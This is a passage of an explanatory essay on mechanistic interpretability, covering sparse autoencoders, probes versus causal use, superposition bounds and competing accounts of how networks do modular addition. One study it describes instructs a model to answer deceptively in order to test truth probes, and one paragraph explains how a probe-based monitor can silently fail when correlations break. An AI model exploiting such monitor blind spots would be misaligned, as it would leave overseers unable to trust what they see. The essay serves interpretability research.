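The same researchers also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, so they could check which features an autoencoder recovered. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, three of four popular kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were mostly the most frequent ones. Yet all four autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations, so a dictionary can describe activations fairly well using features that are mostly wrong. Dictionaries can also differ from one training run to the next. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that about 35% of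 one dictionary's latents appeared in none of eight others trained on the same data with different random seeds.

### Information that a probe can read

When a probe predicts a property from activations, its success shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the network uses it. Researchers knew this well before sparse autoencoders became popular. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes networks trained on artificial tasks in which a probe could recover a property well above chance even when the property was random noise irrelevant to the task. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a more informative test, which removes a property from the activations and measures whether the network gets worse at its main task.

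Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared what a probe detects with what affects a model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False". They ranked the 16,384 latents of a sparse autoencoder at one layer by how closely their directions matched that of an existing truth probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both lists, though chance would give fewer than one.

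Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. This comparison somewhat favours the shared latents, because the researchers selected them for their estimated effect on the answer. When they chose the latents on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for the shared latents against 8.5% for the probe-only ones. The probe's ranking also ignored how active each latent was, and removing latents selected with activity taken into account changed 17.6% of the answers. The probe relied on both information the model uses and information the model hardly uses, and the two could not be separated from the probe's weights alone.

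In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied six Pythia models at eight training checkpoints each. Probes could read the correct answer to simple tasks almost perfectly from the earliest checkpoint, 1,000 steps into training. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, adding the probe's direction to the activations had no more effect than adding a random direction. Xun concludes that information becomes readable long before it influences behaviour.

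The failed interventions are weaker evidence than they seem that the network doesn't use the information, because the best direction for detecting a property is generally not the best one for changing it. A network could use the information and still not respond to a change along the probe's direction. The model's outputs are better evidence. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the largest model's output distinguished right from wrong answers with a score of only 0.524 early in training, while a probe on its activations scored at least 0.99. The output's score rose to 0.909 by the end. For much of training, the model's activations contained information about which answers were right, but the model made little use of it.

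*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports informative probes in Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, two models that handle both images and text. Changing the activations along the probed direction had a large, selective effect in Chameleon-7B but no reliable effect in BAGEL. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines mechanistic interpretability in a way that excludes work relying on probes alone.

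### Adding capacity to a decomposition

If a dictionary contains features that the model does not use, a larger dictionary can contain more of them. Feature splitting is the familiar sign of this, and it may remove the category that the model does use. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an example in which separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks replace a single latent for punctuation.

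Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether VPD has the same problem. They decomposed the small language model again with half, one, two and four times the original number of available subcomponents, and counted those that were active at least once in a million tokens. The count stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available rose from about 19,500 to 156,000. Accuracy and sparsity also stayed roughly constant. For transcoders, by contrast, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

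The researchers attribute the difference to the requirement that unneeded subcomponents be removable in any combination, which also excludes the lookup table. The flat count is good evidence that the number of subcomponents reflects the network and VPD's training objective rather than how many the researchers make available. It does not show that VPD finds the right subcomponents, because VPD could merge several mechanisms into one subcomponent at every capacity and give the same wrong count each time.

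To check whether the extra transcoder latents were fragments of old ones, the researchers compared the directions that latents write to. Of the latents in a transcoder with about 4,000 entries, 57.0% had more than one close match in a transcoder with about 32,000. For VPD, only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest. This comparison is less convincing than the count, because VPD's subcomponents generally match poorly between runs and few would have two close matches in any case. Across random seeds, the average similarity of a whole subcomponent to its nearest counterpart was 0.28, on a scale where 1 means identical. Transcoder latents trained in the usual way scored 0.81 for single layers, but that figure compares single vectors, so a high score is easier to achieve.

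Two latents that write in similar directions may also respond to different things. A model could use separate mechanisms to respond to Siamese and Persian cats even if both made the word "purred" more likely. So as the number of transcoder latents grows, some of the new ones may correspond to separate mechanisms in the model. Identifying which ones do requires the kind of test that VPD applies to weights, not just a count of latents.

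### Storing features and computing them

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that every feature a network could store has its own computation. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that computing features takes far more neurons than storing them. Storing $m$ features, of which only a few are present at once, can take as few as $O(\log m)$ neurons, where the notation leaves out constant factors. Computing $m$ features takes at least on the order of

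$$\sqrt{m \log m}$$

neurons for a broad class of tasks. Equivalently, $n$ neurons can compute at most $O(n^2/\log n)$ features, whereas the number they can store grows exponentially with $n$.

The lower bound comes from counting the possible orders of a set of features. Suppose a network must rearrange $m$ features into any order its designer chooses, and only its weights can change with the order. Ten features have $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ possible orders, so the weights must contain at least 22 bits to specify one. A million features require about 18.5 million bits. At eight bits per weight, that takes 2.3 million weights, or a square matrix about 1,500 neurons wide. The argument does not depend on how the network works, and Adler and Shavit extend it to networks that make some mistakes.

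The following figures are calculated with all constants set to 1, so they show how fast the requirements grow but not how many neurons a real network needs.

| Features $m$ | Neurons to store them, $\log_2 m$ | Neurons to compute them, $\sqrt{m\log_2 m}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 million | 20 | 4,500 |
| 1 trillion | 40 | 6.3 million |

Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that nearly reach the bound, using on the order of $\sqrt{m}\,\log m$ neurons. Their networks compute features such as "$A$ and $B$ are both present". In the simplest case, each output has a random set of neurons, and both of its inputs feed every neuron in that set. Each neuron adds the inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, which gives 1 if both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. The sets overlap, which creates small errors that further averaging and thresholds remove.

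These results support the limits mentioned earlier, which are exponential for features and roughly quadratic for mechanisms. A layer that stored as many features as possible could not process each of them in its own way. But the theorem does not show that trained networks store more features than they can process individually. The bound also limits how many features the earlier layers can compute, so any large surplus would have to come from the input or arise as a by-product, like the structure that random networks inherit from text.

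The theorem also concerns families of tasks in which each feature may need different treatment. It holds for almost every task in such a family, but some tasks are much easier. For example, a network needs no information about individual features to leave them all in their original order, and a single rotation can move them all at once. A network can therefore act on more features than the bound allows if it treats them alike, and those features would then share a mechanism. Adler and Shavit note other limits: their tasks are Boolean, and the size of their construction grows exponentially with the number of features present at the same time.

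### Predicting a model without its mechanisms

A feature can be useful without having its own mechanism. A commenter on the post by Apollo Research argued that sparse autoencoders are valuable mostly because they find terms that people understand. If a dictionary has latents for "red square" and "red circle" while the model uses colour and shape separately, a person still learns that the model represents red things. The combined effect of the two latents should also show what the model does with red.

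One of the post's authors replied that the same defence would justify using the model's neurons, which describe its activations with no error. If researchers have to study later computations to work out which combinations of latents matter, the dictionary has not found the model's variables. The commenter answered that knowing which concepts a model represents, even without knowing how, is very different from not knowing the concepts at all. That is fair, although the difference is smaller if many neurons are interpretable too, as recent work suggests.

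Such features are easiest to defend when nobody needs to intervene on the model. *Position* (2025) recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts, and a latent can draw attention to an unexpected pattern in a large set of texts whether or not the model acts on it. Xun points out that probes could still give early warning of a problem in models that do not respond to steering.

Such predictions depend on a correlation that may not last. Suppose two numbers have always lain on a curve, and a network uses only the first. A monitor that reads the second can predict the network's behaviour perfectly until an input falls off the curve, and then it fails without warning. Tiwari and colleagues observed a milder version of this failure. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe shifted the probe's reading by 24% on average but left about 94% of the model's answers unchanged.

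## The same features under different algorithms

A complete list of the features a network uses might still not determine how it computes its answer. Small networks trained on modular addition have become a standard test case because they tend to represent numbers in the same way even when they seem to add them differently.

Addition modulo 12 works like adding hours on a clock. Nine hours after 5 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 5 + 9 = 2. Networks trained on this task often store each number as a point on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and there are at least two ways to compute the point for 2 from the points for 5 and 9.

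### Two ways to add on a circle

Put each number $n$ at $30n$ degrees, so that 5 is at 150° and 9 is at 270°. One method adds the angles. The total is 420°, a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2. A network stores coordinates rather than angles, so to add angles it has to multiply coordinates:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta, \qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

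The other method averages the two points. The point for 5 is $(-0.87, 0.5)$ and the point for 9 is $(0, -1)$, so their average is about $(-0.43, -0.25)$, which lies at 210° and only 0.5 from the centre. Doubling its angle gives 420°, or 60° again. The method needs this doubling because pairs with the same sum can have averages on opposite sides of the centre. The average for 0 + 2 lies at 30°, directly opposite 210°, and doubling either angle gives 60°.

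Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named these methods. The Clock adds angles. In the Pizza, the averages for each sum fall in a pair of opposite slices. Both methods give every candidate answer $c$ a score, and the network's prediction is the answer with the highest score. For a modulus $p$,

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

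where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and the frequency $k$ is the number of times that the numbers from 0 to $p-1$ go round the circle. For 5 + 9, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 and its neighbours 0.87. The Pizza gives them 0.5 and 0.43, so it also picks 2, but by half the margin.

The extra factor in the Pizza's formula is the distance of the average from the centre. This distance is zero for two opposite points, because their average is the centre. The pairs 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different sums, 8 and 10, but the same average, so the network cannot distinguish them. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. If the numbers go round the circle once, the average of 0 and 29 is only 0.03 from the centre. A network can compensate by using several circles with different frequencies. If the numbers go round 17 times, the average of 0 and 29 is 0.44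 from the centre.

ReLU neurons can approximately double an angle. Two of them can compute an absolute value, since $|z| = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$, and $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$. The Pizza algorithm therefore doesn't need to multiply one input by the other.

### Telling the networks apart

Zhong and colleagues trained two small transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, so its attention layer could only add the vectors for the two numbers. Both learned to place the numbers on circles, and a researcher who looked only at the circles would have described the two models the same way.

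If a network multiplies $a$'s coordinates by $b$'s, the effect of a small change to either vector depends on the other. If it adds the vectors first, the same change to either vector has the same effect. In one test, Zhong and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between the gradients with respect to the two vectors, which they called gradient symmetricity. It was 99.37% with constant attention and 33.36% with ordinary attention.

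Another test, distance irrelevance, measures how much the score of the correct answer varies among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, relative to its variation over all pairs. A low value means the score depends mostly on the difference, as it would with the Pizza's extra factor. The value was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

The researchers also removed all but one circle from the vectors for the numbers. The constant-attention network's accuracy then fell to 32.8% overall and to zero at particular differences, as expected from the blind spot. The other network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With one circle left, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

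When Zhong and colleagues varied the mix of constant and ordinary attention, networks switched fairly sharply from one pattern to the other. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to switch. Some networks seemed to fall between the two patterns, perhaps with a Clock on some circles and a Pizza on others.

### From multiplication to integration

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) identified the Clock in a transformer that adds modulo 113. The model used five frequencies. For each one, they found directions in the MLP layer that closely matched $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$, and concluded that the attention and MLP layers together multiply the coordinates of the two numbers.

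Nanda and colleagues had good evidence for what the MLP layer represents. A formula containing products of sines and cosines at a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Keeping only the parts that match $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ lowered the loss by 77%. But a ReLU neuron cannot multiply two inputs, and they did not explain how a layer of such neurons computes products.

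One later hypothesis was that the layer approximates squares with straight segments and subtracts them, since

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}.$$

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found a different answer for networks with constant attention. Each neuron has a phase $\phi$. Apart from the Pizza's extra factor, its activation is proportional to $\mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(w(a+b)/2 + \phi)]$, and its contribution to the score of $c$ is that activation times $\cos(wc + 2\phi)$. The phase in the output is almost exactly twice the phase in the input. If the phases are spread evenly, the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

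$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

Each neuron works like one rectangle in an approximation of the area under a curve. For the correct answer, the exact integral is 0.667. Eight evenly spaced neurons can give 0.79, and sixteen can give 0.69. In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, the average approximation error was between 3% and 5% at each frequency. In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. The errors in those 100 networks were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

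They also used the integral to prove limits on the error without running the layer on every pair of numbers. These limits, between 48% and 70%, are much looser than the true errors, so the account leaves something out. But they could not have derived the limits from a table of inputs and outputs, which makes the limits much better evidence about how the layer works than a formula fitted to its activations.

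The same analysis explained why the Clock formula fitted the main example's scores better than the Pizza formula, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86, even though these networks had the constant attention associated with the Pizza. Yip and colleagues traced this to weaker signals in the neurons at twice the main frequency. These signals add to the correct score where the Pizza's factor is near zero. For example, subtracting $0.42\cos(w(a-b))$ from that factor would keep it between 0.42 and 0.72 instead of between 0 and 1. The scores would then look much like a Clock's although most of the computation still followed the Pizza, so a researcher who had only the scores would probably have misidentified the algorithm.

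### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one strategy, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem shows how to find a number from its remainders. If a whole number between 0 and 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each frequency in a network narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and several frequencies together leave only one. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

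This account unifies the networks by leaving out how they compute each frequency's contribution. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a graph-search algorithm, which programmers can implement with different data structures. They accept that Clock and Pizza circuits could differ greatly at the lower level, so their account does not contradict that of Zhong and colleagues.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the two kinds of transformer implement the same algorithm. They describe a neuron in the first MLP layer by the formula

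$$\cos(wa + \phi_L) + \cos(wb + \phi_R).$$

If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the neurons of one frequency represent only the sum of the two points, and over all inputs these sums fill a disc. If the phases are unrelated, the neurons keep the two points separate, and the activations form a torus, the surface of a ring. A pure Clock would produce a circle. The researchers trained 703 networks of each of four designs. Both kinds of transformer mostly had nearly equal phases, and the two networks they downloaded from Zhong and colleagues both produced discs. Only the design that received the two vectors side by side produced a torus.

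This is strong evidence against a pure Clock in the first layer, even with ordinary attention, but weaker evidence that the algorithms are the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also repeated the earlier measurements, and gradient symmetricity still distinguished most networks in one group from those in the other. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, the groups were 0.78 apart in gradient symmetricity but only 0.21 apart in distance irrelevance. Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also contained a term that depends directly on $a+b$, which the researchers attribute to attention acting as a weak nonlinearity. Most likely, ordinary attention adds some multiplication to a computation that otherwise resembles the Pizza. Two networks can therefore have discs of the same shape and still differ in how one input changes the effect of the other.

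Conversely, one algorithm can work on different features. *The Discrete-Log Clock*, a 2026 paper on modular multiplication, found that transformers turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, a network can add their positions in this list, 2 and 3, and look up the fifth entry, which is 5. The numbers again lie on circles, but in the list's order. Earlier researchers had looked for circles in the ordinary order. The network's representation had seemed to need every frequency, and the simple features became visible only when researchers considered the right algorithm.

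### A longer list of features

Someone who thinks features determine mechanisms could reply that the list of features was too short. The Clock and the Pizza start and finish with the same features, but only the Pizza has the average of the two points as an intermediate feature. A list that included the features at every step would distinguish the two methods.

That is a good reply for this pair of methods, but it does not work in general. Nanda and colleagues already had the features on both sides of the MLP layer, and those features left open whether the layer used squares or an integral. Adding every neuron's activation to the list of features would help, but the list would then record everything that happened in the network, and a feature would no longer have to be a meaningful property.

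Even a complete record of a network's activations would not always be enough to identify its algorithm. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation $x$, and a third neuron also has to output $x$. It could copy the first neuron, copy the second, or average the two. These three networks have identical activations on every input, and so identical features, but deleting the first neuron sets the output to zero in the first network, leaves it unchanged in the second, and halves it in the third. A researcher has to look at the weights or intervene to tell them apart.

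### What access to the weights adds

The psychologist John Anderson raised a similar problem about minds in 1978. Psychologists disagreed about whether people think in mental pictures or in something more like sentences. Anderson argued that they could not decide between these theories from behaviour alone, because a theory has to specify both a representation and the processes that use it. If someone changes the representation, they can also change the processes so that the theory still predicts the same behaviour.

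Suppose that in one theory the mind turns a representation $r$ into $P(r)$, and that $f$ translates each representation of that kind into one of another kind. In a rival theory, the mind turns $f(r)$ into $f(P(r))$. The two theories predict the same behaviour as long as no two representations have the same translation. The rival process may be much more complicated, but the behaviour does not rule it out.

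Besides observing a network's behaviour, interpretability researchers can read every weight and change any activation, so they know exactly what arithmetic the network performs. They still have to choose how to translate that arithmetic into the steps of an algorithm that a person can follow. Two studies tested how much freedom they have in that choice.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 parts of the network that could each reproduce its outputs perfectly without the rest. For each part, they found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR.

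One neuron can have several interpretations. If its activation is the sum of two binary inputs, it is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron can be read as an OR gate if both 1 and 2 count as "true", or as an AND gate if only 2 does. Neither label describes the neuron completely, so some of the ambiguity comes from allowing only logic gates as explanations.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that could represent its variables. They tested each match with an interchange intervention, which involves running the network on two inputs, copying the matched neurons' activations from one run into the other, and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

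As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first method and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. No network had exactly one interpretation under the first method, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match under the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that reproduced their output.

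These results are strong evidence that the usual tests do not pick out a single explanation, at least in small networks, but they do not show that stricter tests would fail too. A part that works by itself can still misdescribe the whole network. A lookup table with this problem led Bushnaq and colleagues to require that unneeded components be removable in any combination. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. They found that preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out.

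Before an interchange intervention, researchers often transform a layer's activations so that each variable of the algorithm has its own coordinates. They usually allow only linear transformations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any reversible transformation is allowed, every network matches every algorithm under fairly weak assumptions.

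The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that the later layers can produce every output. A powerful enough transformation can then identify the input from the activations, compute the values of the algorithm's variables, and store them in separate coordinates. After the researcher changes a variable, the reverse transformation can produce an activation that makes the network give the required output. The transformation therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to be able to produce the outputs.

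The experiments support this. One task was to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben were at the shop, and Ben gave a pen to" with the right name. When nonlinear transformations were allowed, language models with random weights passed 100% of the interchange tests for an algorithm that solves the task. The smallest trained models also matched the algorithm, although they could not do the task. On another task, comparing pairs of objects, random networks passed over 80% of the tests.

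The proof doesn't apply if the transformations are restricted to linear ones, but Sutter and colleagues point out that this restriction assumes networks store features linearly. A linear transformation may miss a variable that is stored nonlinearly. The researchers know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. They did find that as training progressed, a simpler transformation was enough for a perfect match. We may therefore learn more about a network from how complex the transformation has to be than from whether one exists.

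So access to the weights reduces Anderson's problem but does not eliminate it. Researchers can use gradients and interventions to refute the claim that a particular network only averages its inputs. But they cannot choose among all possible descriptions this way unless they also limit how features may be stored and how complicated an explanation may be.

### From memorised cases to primitives

A less strict view is that features lie along a range. At one end, each feature stands for a single memorised input. In the middle, features divide the inputs into cases, and the network treats all inputs within a case alike. At the other end, features are the true primitives, the variables that the network uses in its computation.

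A model could name blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes in pictures by using colour and shape separately, as in the earlier example of coloured squares and circles. A researcher with 20 pictures could describe this model with those two features, with four (one for each kind of object) or with 20 (one for each picture). The two-feature description gives the model's primitives, but all three descriptions predict its answers on these pictures.

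The descriptions in the middle of the range can be useful. Software testers often divide inputs into groups that a program should handle in the same way, and test a few from each. Likewise, if the model's activations are similar for all red eggs, a researcher can check red eggs as a group instead of one picture at a time. A description in terms of memorised cases can even be correct when the network has memorised the facts, as it probably has with celebrities' birthdays.

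Descriptions of a network that does modular addition have a similar range. A table of all 3,481 pairs modulo 59 describes the network's behaviour perfectly. Sorting the pairs by their difference shows where one of the Pizza's circles is unreliable. The description in terms of an integral comes closest to the primitives of the MLP layer. Yip and colleagues compare such descriptions by how much computation it takes to check the network's behaviour using each one. The table saves no computation, because checking it means running the network on every pair.

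This view conflicts with the hope that a network has a single correct decomposition, which Sharkey and colleagues expressed as "carving neural networks at their joints". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* argues against that hope by comparison with biology, where researchers explain the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and no level is the only real one. The paper argues that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand, predict and control the network, and that the best choice can change with their purpose.

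The comparison with biology is a persuasive argument that a system can be explained at several levels, but descriptions of organs and cells do not contradict each other. Méloux and colleagues looked for contradictory explanations, after fixing the purpose and the kind of simplification in advance. Two conflicting explanations of the same step cannot both be true, even if they serve different purposes. The claims that a network multiplies two numbers and that it only averages them imply different gradients, so at least one of them must be wrong.

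Descriptions that agree on every known input can also differ in what they predict for new ones. If the model with the coloured objects receives a picture of a red sphere, the four-feature description does not cover it. Someone who knows that the model represents colour and shape separately can at least predict that it will register the colour.
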